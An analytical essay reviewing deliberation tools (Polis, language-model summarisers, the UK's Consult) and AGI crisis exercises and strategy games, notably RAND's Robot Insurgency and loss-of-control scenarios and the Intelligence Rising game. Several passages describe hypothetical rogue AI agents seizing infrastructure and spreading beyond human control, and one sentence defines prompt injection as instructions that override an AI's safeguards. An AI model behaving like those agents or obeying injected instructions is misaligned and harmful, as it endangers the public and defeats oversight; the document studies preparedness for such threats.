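The comparison also depends on what counts as an innovative idea. Zhao and colleagues treat the selection for action plans as "ground truth", but nobody had checked whether those ideas were new to the Navy or would work. Since the chosen cards also had long chains of replies, agreement with the selection may partly reflect popularity. A further test compared how well each measure predicted the "thumbs" that players gave, and the number of replies did better than any score from the program. Only plans could receive thumbs, so this test also depends on the selection. Zhao, who supervised the thesis,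 is also one of the program's developers. A stronger test would have officers who had not seen the game rate a random sample of cards for novelty, then compare their ratings with the program's for cards of similar length.

### Sorting by who agrees with whom

Polis is open-source software that sorts statements by the votes of different groups, which makes it hard for one large faction to decide the outcome. The convener, the body running the consultation, posts short statements. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each one and can add their own, but cannot reply to anyone else's. Suppose that six sailors vote on three statements, with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

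| Sailor | An AI may steer alone at night | A person must approve every shot | Crews should practise with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Cho | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Eve | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | −1 | 1 | not seen |

Finn left before the third statement came up and so has no vote on it. Polis fills such gaps with the average vote on the statement, which here is 0.6 (Grossi 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*). It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which voters differ most, and keeps the first two so that each voter can be plotted as a point on a flat map. In this example, the first direction is mostly disagreement over steering and shooting, and the second is mostly the vote on practice. Grossi objects that the method was not designed for yes-or-no data.

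Polis then groups the points with an algorithm called k-means, which places a set number of centres on the map so that voters are as close as possible to their nearest centre. Polis tries several numbers of groups and picks one. With fewer than twelve voters, it allows only two groups, so Dev joins Ana, Ben and Cho even though he disagrees with them about practice. Eve and Finn form the other group.

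To find statements that both groups accept, Polis estimates how likely each group is to agree and multiplies the two estimates. Each estimate is the number of agreements plus one, divided by the number of votes plus two, so that a few votes cannot produce an estimate of 0 or 1. The statements about steering and practice each received four agreements, so they would tie if Polis only counted agreements. For steering, the estimates are (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.83 for the first group and (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.25 for the second, which multiply to 0.21. For practice, they are (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) and (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 0.67 each, which multiply to 0.44. Practice ranks higher because neither group rejects it.

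The result still depends on choices that participants never see. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the voting records of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, conveners rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted, and other participants voted on fewer than half of the submissions. More people had passed on the rejected statements than on others, but the rejected statements had not provoked much more disagreement.

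The software also selects which statements each participant sees, favouring those that have drawn agreement. After ten votes, and with everything else equal, a statement that everybody accepted gets 121 times the weight of one that everybody rejected. A bug switched this preference off from March 2025 to July 2026. In conversations where most submitted statements stayed open for voting, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of those available, so most of the table was empty and the software had to fill it in.

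The number of groups is less reliable than it looks, though press reports often present it as the main finding. Polis always looks for at least two groups, so it cannot show that a public holds one broadly shared view. It also starts each new grouping from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone in 112 conversations. He got the same number in 70 of them, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He does not claim that his numbers are better, and advises conveners to run their own analysis once voting has closed. He also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on the mathematics of voting than by one from Polis.

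The best-known government use of Polis helped Taiwan decide how to regulate Uber. Gelauff describes how a company, Anthropic, used it to involve about a thousand American adults in drafting principles for a language model. In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used a different platform to ask several hundred citizens how AI could help keep online information trustworthy. All three exercises concerned rules for technology already in use. People could vote on statements about 2040 in Polis just as easily, but the votes would show which hopes and fears different groups share, and even a fear that everyone shares may be mistaken.

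### Summaries by language models

A language model can now read 9,000 cards in minutes and write the admiral's page directly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this kind of work. Its researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinion on each of ten public questions and had the models summarise the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it captured what they thought. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score the summaries from 0 to 1.

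For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. All the models represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. For these opinions, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 between groups picked at random.

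These gaps are small but not trivial, since the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in overall score. Their size is uncertain because the judge model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48). The summaries stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to work from. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. For an idea game, though, the opinions with unusual content matter most, because they are the closest thing in this test to the outliers the Navy said it wanted.

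*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving a group out of a summary from misreporting what it said. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader who knows the speaker's position may notice a misreport, but nothing in the summary shows what is missing.

Governments already use such tools on consultations. The UK government's Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit and approve it, and the tool then assigns every response to those themes. Public Sector Executive reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have reread every one. The Department for Transport has put 200,000 responses through a similar tool and estimates that it saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost.

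The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives Consult agreement scores of 0.79 and 0.82 on the water responses, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another. These figures, which come from the tool's owner, suggest that Consult sorts responses about as consistently as people do. But they don't measure whether the list of themes includes every important one, and a point that only one person raises is unlikely to get its own theme. That may matter little when ministers want to know what most respondents think about water companies, but in an open call for outlying ideas, the sorting could remove the ideas the sponsor was looking for.

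## Crisis role-play exercises about artificial general intelligence

In a crisis exercise, about a dozen people sit round a table, hear that something has gone badly wrong, and have less than an hour to agree on advice. Players of the Singularity game, by contrast, had a week to write their cards, and the situation in the game did not worsen during that time. RAND runs crisis exercises about AGI for officials, researchers and people from industry. It calls them "Day After AGI" exercises because they adapt an older RAND method, the Day After, and runs them on a platform named Infinite Potential.

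### Why rehearse a crisis

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reason for the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They argue that AGI could have very large effects, but nobody knows what form they will take, so the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. Policy will more probably develop in response to specific incidents. The government can still prepare by working out what information, tools and plans it would need, and a rehearsal is a quick way to find out which of them it lacks.

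The step from uncertainty to crisis needs the most support, since governments sometimes regulate things they understand poorly. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) defends it with examples from American foreign policy. George W. Bush meant to reduce the country's commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East when he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of predictable relations with Moscow. In Chorev and Predd's view, policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take. They think leaders could be forced to deal with AI in the same way this decade, whether or not one is optimistic about the technology.

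Their examples show that events can overturn a government's plans, but not how often governments act in time, because such a list leaves out crises that were prevented. American policy in autumn 2026 does fit the argument. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that the White House has refused to regulate AI and prefers that companies promise to police themselves.

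Smith and colleagues hold that games are a suitable way to prepare for problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they affect one another. The players' decisions and arguments give researchers a first idea of how the problem is structured. A planner could also learn something by auditing power stations or reading old emergency plans, but would first have to know which ones to examine.

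One objection to these exercises is that they take the crisis for granted. A government that concentrates on the aftermath may neglect prevention, and some crises might leave nobody able to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, and disputes, a common view that if people fail to align superintelligent AI (to make it pursue the goals they intend), humanity will permanently lose control of its future. On that view, a response plan is useless. Many of RAND's players came close to agreeing, because they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue AI agents had spread as widely as the scenario described.

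RAND replies that people discover what they should have done beforehand by imagining that they failed to do it. In some sessions, the facilitator asks players to "backcast", or work backwards from the crisis to steps that could have prevented it or made it milder. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of the organisation's work is that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. RAND treats rehearsal as only part of a policy. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends preparing for contingencies such as loss of control alongside several other measures, including finding military uses for AI.

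This reply answers only part of the objection. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that players of the rogue-AI scenario wanted to have ready. Most of them would help a government identify, contain or survive an attack by rogue agents, but none would stop a company from building such agents or losing control of them. The lists focus on response because RAND had asked what a government would need to respond. An administration that based its whole AI policy on them would have no rules about what companies may train.

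### A two-hour session

RAND chooses ten to sixteen people for each exercise based on their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. In most of the published scenarios they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. Some other groups play no roles and draw on their own experience.

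The action takes place 12 to 18 months after the session. Players assume that technology, politics and the weaknesses of computer networks have changed little by then, except where the scenario states otherwise. RAND chose the short interval because AI is improving quickly. Officials can also use what they already know, which they could not do in a game set in 2040. The drawback is an odd combination of assumptions, in which AI agents can suddenly seize factories around the world but defences have not improved.

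In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, the committee learns of a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, such as driverless cars, drones, robots, waterworks and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and American intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible. An expert briefs the players and answers questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. To save time, they start from courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, such as military action against states that may be involved and a shutdown of digital systems.

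The second turn is set a week later. The committee now hears that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, that these agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, and that nobody knows their goals. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them what they now think of their first advice.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so a committee that grounded every drone in the country hears the same news as one that did nothing. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definitions, the session is therefore a tabletop exercise, not a game. Players learn what they would want to do, but not whether it would have worked. However, the fixed script lets RAND compare what different groups said about the same events.

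Nobody has to play a machine cleverer than themselves either, because in Robot Insurgency the AI agents act but never communicate.

### What the note-takers write down

At least one note-taker records the discussion and listens for three things. The first is what RAND calls "key issues", the judgements that the players' advice depends on, such as who launched the attack. The note-taker also records what information the players would need to make these judgements. The second is capabilities, meaning tools or skills that the players wish the government had. The third is playbooks, the response plans that somebody should have written before the crisis.

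RAND wants note-takers to record needs that the discussion implies as well as those that players state. Suppose the player acting as Treasury Secretary asks how long people will be able to buy food if the payment networks are shut down. The note-taker would enter the side effects of a shutdown as a key issue. She might also add a backup payment system as a capability and a staged shutdown as a playbook, although the player asked for neither.

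Analysts who watched the sessions then compare notes from several runs and write the after-action report. Readers cannot always tell whether a player asked for something or an analyst inferred the need for it. Smith and colleagues often mark an inference by writing that a discussion "implied" a need, but they include no transcripts, so readers cannot check it.

People who have just failed to stop a fictional disaster will also ask for many new capabilities. The after-action report on Robot Insurgency gives no costs for the capabilities players requested, so it cannot help a budget official choose between, say, backup systems for hospitals and faster analysis of AI models. Players might have dropped some requests if they had been required to pay for the rest.

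### Robot Insurgency and the question of blame

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months from spring 2025. All four groups spent much of the first turn trying to work out who had attacked, because their response depended on it. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

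A country cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a committee that guessed wrong in the first turn could have started a war with a government whose help it needed in the second. Players asked for a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

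The question of who was to blame was important partly because of how RAND designed the exercise. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and put uncertainty about it first among the decisions for the first turn, so the players could hardly avoid the subject. The players themselves observed that the best responses to different attackers are incompatible, and they listed measures that avoid this problem. Planners could use both the observation and the list even if they don't believe that AI agents will ever seize a factory.

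In the second turn, every group wanted to fight back, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also wanted to understand the agents' goals and "psychology", but could not, because RAND had given the agents no known motives.

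Other subjects came up in only some of the runs. Two groups discussed the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, since vigilantes could also wreck equipment that the response depended on. In two runs with backcasting, players debated building shutdown switches into networked products. They worried about security and civil rights, and some argued that the switches must be physical because an intruder could disable software ones.

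Only one group pointed out that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks as well, so the government could not rely on those networks for coordination. Most of the other plans depend on whether this is right. Ranking points by how many groups raised them would have put this one near the bottom.

How far the four runs show what officials would do depends on who was in the room. Smith and colleagues give the numbers for each run, to which the totals here are added:

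| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and 11 of the 17 current and former officials were in the fourth group. The officials included former deputy secretaries, serving political appointees, military officers and civil servants, and RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. But the third group consisted mostly of junior analysts playing cabinet members. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether experience in government changes the advice, but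 Smith and colleagues don't do this. When they report that something happened in "two exercises", they also don't say which two.

RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added officials from agencies that AGI might affect, people whom other invitees or its own experts recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it probably under-represents officials who think the subject is fanciful, some of whom would help respond to a real crisis.

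Smith and colleagues describe their results as an initial view and their list of capabilities as incomplete, and they mention that they made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. They intend to do many more runs before judging which policies are best. They also plan to give future players some of what earlier players wanted, such as rapid attribution or a finished playbook to criticise. This would be a better test than asking more players what they want. For example, if a group that knows the culprit from the start still cannot agree on what to do, attribution was not the main obstacle.

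### Two Moonshots and the question of time

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that six groups played. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

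The players had no way to judge whether either claim was true, though they knew who was involved and nobody had died. They also disagreed about what it would mean for China to reach AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an early lead would last.

The players acting as cabinet members disagreed about what AGI meant, and this affected how much time they thought was left and therefore what they advised the mock president. A player who thinks of AGI as software that can do most office work may expect years of gradual adoption, while one who thinks of it as a decisive weapon may feel that the country has only weeks. Players who believed that the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

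The groups often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulation, and some players wanted to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down Chinese work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Both positions are common in the public debate on AI, and the players may have held them before the exercise. The exercise did show that the two camps disagreed about which danger was greater, so evidence on that question might change their minds.

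### Viral Uplift and later scenarios

RAND gathered far more players for a scenario about biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

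Players argued over whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". If AI mainly speeds up the work of people who could already make a dangerous virus, governments might do best to watch those people. If it also enables people who could not make one before, there are too many people to watch, and restricting the AI models looks more attractive. The players discussed this choice and the harm that restrictions could do to science and business, so they came closer to addressing prevention than the Robot Insurgency groups.

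Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. The scenario opened with an outbreak, and a different opening might have led them to a different priority. But surveillance would also help against natural epidemics, so a health ministry could justify it even if it doubted that AI would ever design a virus.

NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise on a related subject at the 2025 Munich Security Conference (NTI, 2025). The players were senior figures from government, industry, academia and think tanks in several countries, so they did not have to think as members of one president's cabinet. NTI criticised institutions, in particular the Biological Weapons Convention, which it said lacks the capabilities and agility to keep up with AI.

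RAND has since begun to combine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The five scenarios are Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and three that concern business and civil society, European energy, and the geopolitics of energy on the Korean peninsula. The players had to respond at once and plan for a longer period in which public trust, the economy and technical control might all break down.

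Smith and colleagues had said they would use this kind of synthesis to find capabilities useful in many crises. Pooling the results for this purpose makes sense, because a government that cannot tell which crisis is coming should buy what helps in most of them. But with an average of about five games per scenario, it would be hard to explain why one scenario produced different advice from another.

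RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In its scenario about unrest, China spreads propaganda that plays on American anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to act. They also noticed that state and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies.

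One of RAND's conclusions goes beyond what the exercise can show. RAND reports the players' finding that hostile propaganda succeeds because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the propaganda is convincing. This may well be true, but the players were acting as policymakers, and no members of the public took part. The players could only offer an opinion about the public, which a survey or an experiment could test.

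Across the scenarios, players keep asking for a way to judge technical claims about AI without relying on the AI companies, and for working relations with those companies before anything goes wrong. Because the crises differ so much, this repetition is some evidence that the needs are real. The evidence would be stronger if a separate team had designed some of the exercises and asked different questions.

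### How many sessions, and who pays

Girven put the total at 52 sessions on nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players per session if each lasted two hours. RAND now gives an undated figure of "hundreds" of sessions on the web page of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, loss of control and Societal Warfare cover 53 runs in total, so they describe only a minority of RAND's sessions.

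Girven calls the sessions a "growing empirical base" and says their aim is preparedness, not prediction. For preparedness, it may be enough that an official comes away with a better idea of whom to call, in which case every session is worthwhile even if RAND publishes nothing. An empirical base, however, requires records that other researchers can examine, and how much even a large set of runs could prove is a separate question.

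RAND began the series on its own initiative, without a government commission, and pays for it from operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight donors for Robot Insurgency, including the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the donor adviser Longview, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Several have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND paid for the Societal Warfare games from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts and its investment fund.

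RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and nothing in the reports suggests otherwise. If the funding matters, it is more likely to affect which crises RAND thinks worth playing. Smith and colleagues started with the loss of control of AI, whereas a ministry worried about unemployment would have started with another scenario. They write that they chose to "lean into" this risk because of its potential size, though they admit it is unclear how control would be lost.

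### Exercises that governments run themselves

Governments do not appear to have published an account of any AGI crisis exercise they ran alone in 2025 or 2026. They may have held some in secret, as they do with other crisis exercises. In the publicly known exercises, an outside body usually organises the event and officials take part as players.

Shamir and colleagues describe the closest case, a set of three exercises that RAND Europe developed with Mila, a Canadian research institute, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. All the players were senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, so the exercises are better evidence of what officials would do than Robot Insurgency, where most players were analysts.

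The crisis was also set nearer to the present. Criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the firm that makes it, so acting against the firm means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Ministers can then no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on the first company.

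The officials had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one when they could have been responding. They had no independent way to assess the model's risks and had to rely on what its developer told them. They also lacked a basic survey of how exposed their own infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. A finance ministry could start doing this in its next round of grants, before any crisis.

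On 21 July 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS ran an exercise for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives, with a scenario that began in summer 2027. The committee members played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the agent as trained on Chinese doctrine and on more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Canada's Privy Council Office and CIGI spent a day on scenarios in 2025, but it was not a crisis role-play because nobody had to manage a crisis.

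The exercise simulated a cyber conflict with China, not AGI. According to Defense One (2026), players had to decide which networks to defend first and judge whether moving American forces would deter or provoke China. Only some of the attacks involved AI, including one that used it to spread false information and the last, a prompt injection, in which an attacker slips an AI system instructions that override its safeguards. Organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that the politicians could speak freely.

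Governments do run their own exercises on ordinary AI security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system as they might any other software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal exercise of this kind with private companies in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia. They practised sharing information and working together after an attack on a system that used AI.

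CISA's task was easier than RAND's. CISA's participants already worked in incident response, the kind of attack was familiar, and the agency was writing a playbook that the exercise could directly improve. RAND's players usually ended by asking for a playbook that did not exist. These differences make CISA's exercise a poor guide to how a government would handle AGI, although it is a good example of a rehearsal with a clear use.

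AI companies have started to rehearse AI crises themselves. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, telecommunications, power or water. The planners also consider how to educate Congress after a major incident. A spokesperson for OpenAI said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The article mentions no officials among the players, although RAND's players had concluded that a government would need help from these companies within days.

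## Team strategy games that play out years of AI development

RAND's crisis exercises follow a fixed script, but team strategy games have no script for the later turns. Several teams with conflicting aims act over ten or more simulated years, and what happens in 2030 depends on what they did in 2028 and how the facilitator ruled on it. For example, if a team neglects its computer security, a rival may exploit the weakness. But no two groups face the same events, so it is harder to tell why their decisions differed.

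Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed Intelligence Rising, the best-documented game of this kind about AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 runs of it. The paper calls it a tabletop exercise, but it is a game under the UK Ministry of Defence's definitions because other teams respond to a player's moves.

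### From free role-play to written rules

In 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's web page about the game it inspired. Over the next two years he and others tried out free-form versions. Avin and colleagues count more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. Players represented anything from health ministries and weapons makers to advocacy groups and the United Nations, and could attempt whatever they liked. The organisers asked them to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely.

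The facilitator decided the outcome of each action, sometimes using a random number generator, so the story depended on the facilitator's view of the world. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1 per cent unemployment, a universal basic income and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. Someone had also built AGI by then, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

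These games covered many subjects, but the designers found it hard to see patterns in them. In 2019 they wrote rules for a structured version with eight players in four pairs. Each pair ran one of the American government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. The designers limited the game to states and companies leading AI development because other teams had made little difference in the free-form games. A team that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had few useful moves.

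An online version followed in 2020, and in-person games resumed in 2022, when the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the project. A standard session now lasts about four hours and has four to twelve players. Each turn covers two years, and most games cover ten to fourteen years. Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*) that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work".

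### What a team can do

Each team has a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber). Every turn, it can take two "policy actions", which the players describe in their own words and can be anything from a subsidy to a blockade. A government that uses one action on unemployment and the other on disinformation cannot also work on a treaty in the same turn.

Teams also assign their AI researchers, whom the rules call "talent", to projects on a technology tree, a diagram in which one discovery unlocks the next. The tree in the online version has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level of either branch, research can lead to AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised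 systems that can together do as much. The designers call either one "radically transformative AI", meaning that its effects would be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

New products bring a team money or power but also create "concerns", harmful side effects that somebody has to deal with. Safety research is also on the technology tree and needs the same scarce researchers. Teams can win by accumulating enough power of one kind, but in some endings everybody loses. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

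### One turn, worked through

Suppose a game has reached 2028. The facilitator opens the turn by announcing that Alphabet's automated office assistant has sold well over the past two years and that American unemployment is rising. The teams then negotiate. The American government offers Alphabet light regulation if it publishes its safety research, and Alphabet accepts. China and Tencent agree to pool their cyber power.

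Each team now commits to its moves without seeing the others'. The Americans spend money on retraining and set up a safety institute with Alphabet. China publicly proposes a treaty and secretly orders a raid on Alphabet's computers. Tencent uses both its actions to recruit researchers abroad. Alphabet advertises itself as a responsible company and lobbies for more power stations. Of its six units of talent, it publicly puts two into safety, as it promised, and secretly puts four into a project that would unlock the next level of the tree.

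The facilitator resolves all these moves together. Under the early structured rules, a project gets one die for each unit of talent. Suppose it succeeds if any die shows a five or a six. Alphabet's four dice all fail with a probability of (2/3)⁴, or 0.20, so it has an 80 per cent chance of a breakthrough. If it had divided its researchers equally, its chance would have been 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 per cent. Moving one unit from safety to the secret project raised its chance by ten percentage points in a single turn.

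Suppose the project succeeds. The facilitator compares the attackers' cyber power with Alphabet's and rolls for the raid, which also succeeds. She privately tells Alphabet about its breakthrough and China about the theft. The public news for 2030 mentions only the retraining, the new institute and the proposed treaty. The American players begin the next negotiation thinking the next level is years away, although two other teams have already reached it.

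The dice determined whether the raid succeeded, but the facilitator decided how much the stolen research helped China. She could have ruled that it was of little use without the people who did it, which would have kept China behind and given it more reason to want its treaty.

### The lessons of 43 games

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours altogether. Gruetzemacher and colleagues obtained the lessons by structured elicitation from the game's three senior facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led the process. Each facilitator received from Saeri the notes he had made after his own games, then separately listed what policymakers should know, which storylines had recurred, and how his views had changed. Together, the three then sorted their answers into groups.

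The facilitators filled in the form for only 17 of the games and relied mainly on memory and some reports to clients for the rest, so the study gives few counts. When it describes something as happening in "a large minority" of games, a reader cannot tell whether that means 12 games or 20.

Races were the most persistent pattern. When research was public, the technology companies almost always ended up racing one another. They told governments that safety was important, but left it until late in the game or tried to get governments to pay for it. Governments usually joined the race by funding companies or buying from them. Outright competition between states, which often required nationalisation, was less common. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the party in power in Washington was one of the biggest variables.

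Often several teams reached the most advanced AI in the last turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system meant a bad outcome for everyone. If each of three systems had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three were safe would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one of them usually broke the agreement. Late agreements, negotiated under time pressure, mostly failed. Games went best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on thorough verification, or paused before the highest level of the tree. The facilitators concede that such caution is "perhaps less realistic".

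Theft of research was among the most common events in all the games. Victims often learned of it only near the end, when they found that a rival had the system they had spent the game building. Often one side led in AI and the other in cyber power, so the second side could catch up quickly. The facilitators came to think that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces, because a team can do it in secret.

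Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often. A Chinese blockade of the island slowed American research but seldom decided the game. The greater danger was that a team about to lose the race would attack the leader, sometimes with conventional forces and in a few games with nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy whatever AI systems they had.

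The authors list many limitations. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they had compared notes for years, so they did not reach their shared conclusions independently. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The game also gives start-ups no lasting role, although the authors think start-ups have produced the best AI.

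Players were more comfortable representing Western leaders than Chinese ones. This weakens one of the study's clearer patterns, that the Chinese government and its company act almost as one. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, the two teams sat at the same table and planned together without being told to, but this mainly shows how Europeans and Americans imagine China.

### When the rules supply the result

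In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, a reporter watches a game in Paris and objects that its designers' beliefs are "baked into the game's rules". The designers, he writes, expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and think it very likely to be dangerous, and if they are wrong, the game has little to do with reality. Several of the study's findings do closely match a rule or a habit of the facilitators:

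| What the facilitators report | What the rules or rulings do |
|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly to AI | Companies race ahead and create new concerns unless governments act first |
| Nationalisation is easier in China than in the United States | The American team must pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or lawsuits |
| Teams break their treaties | The facilitator may ask each signatory in secret whether it wants to defect |
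| Humanity's survival comes down to luck | A dice roll is usually necessary at the end, even after a successful treaty |

The first row is the clearest case. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that governments would fall behind unless they acted early. Players could choose whether to act early, and most did not, which is evidence about the players. But the game cannot show that real companies would outpace real governments, because the designers assumed they would.

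One of the game's two stated purposes is also to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. CSER's first listed aim is to make advanced AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies. A game that usually ended with safe AI would serve that aim badly, so the designers have a reason to keep rules that lead to alarming endings, even if they try to be fair.

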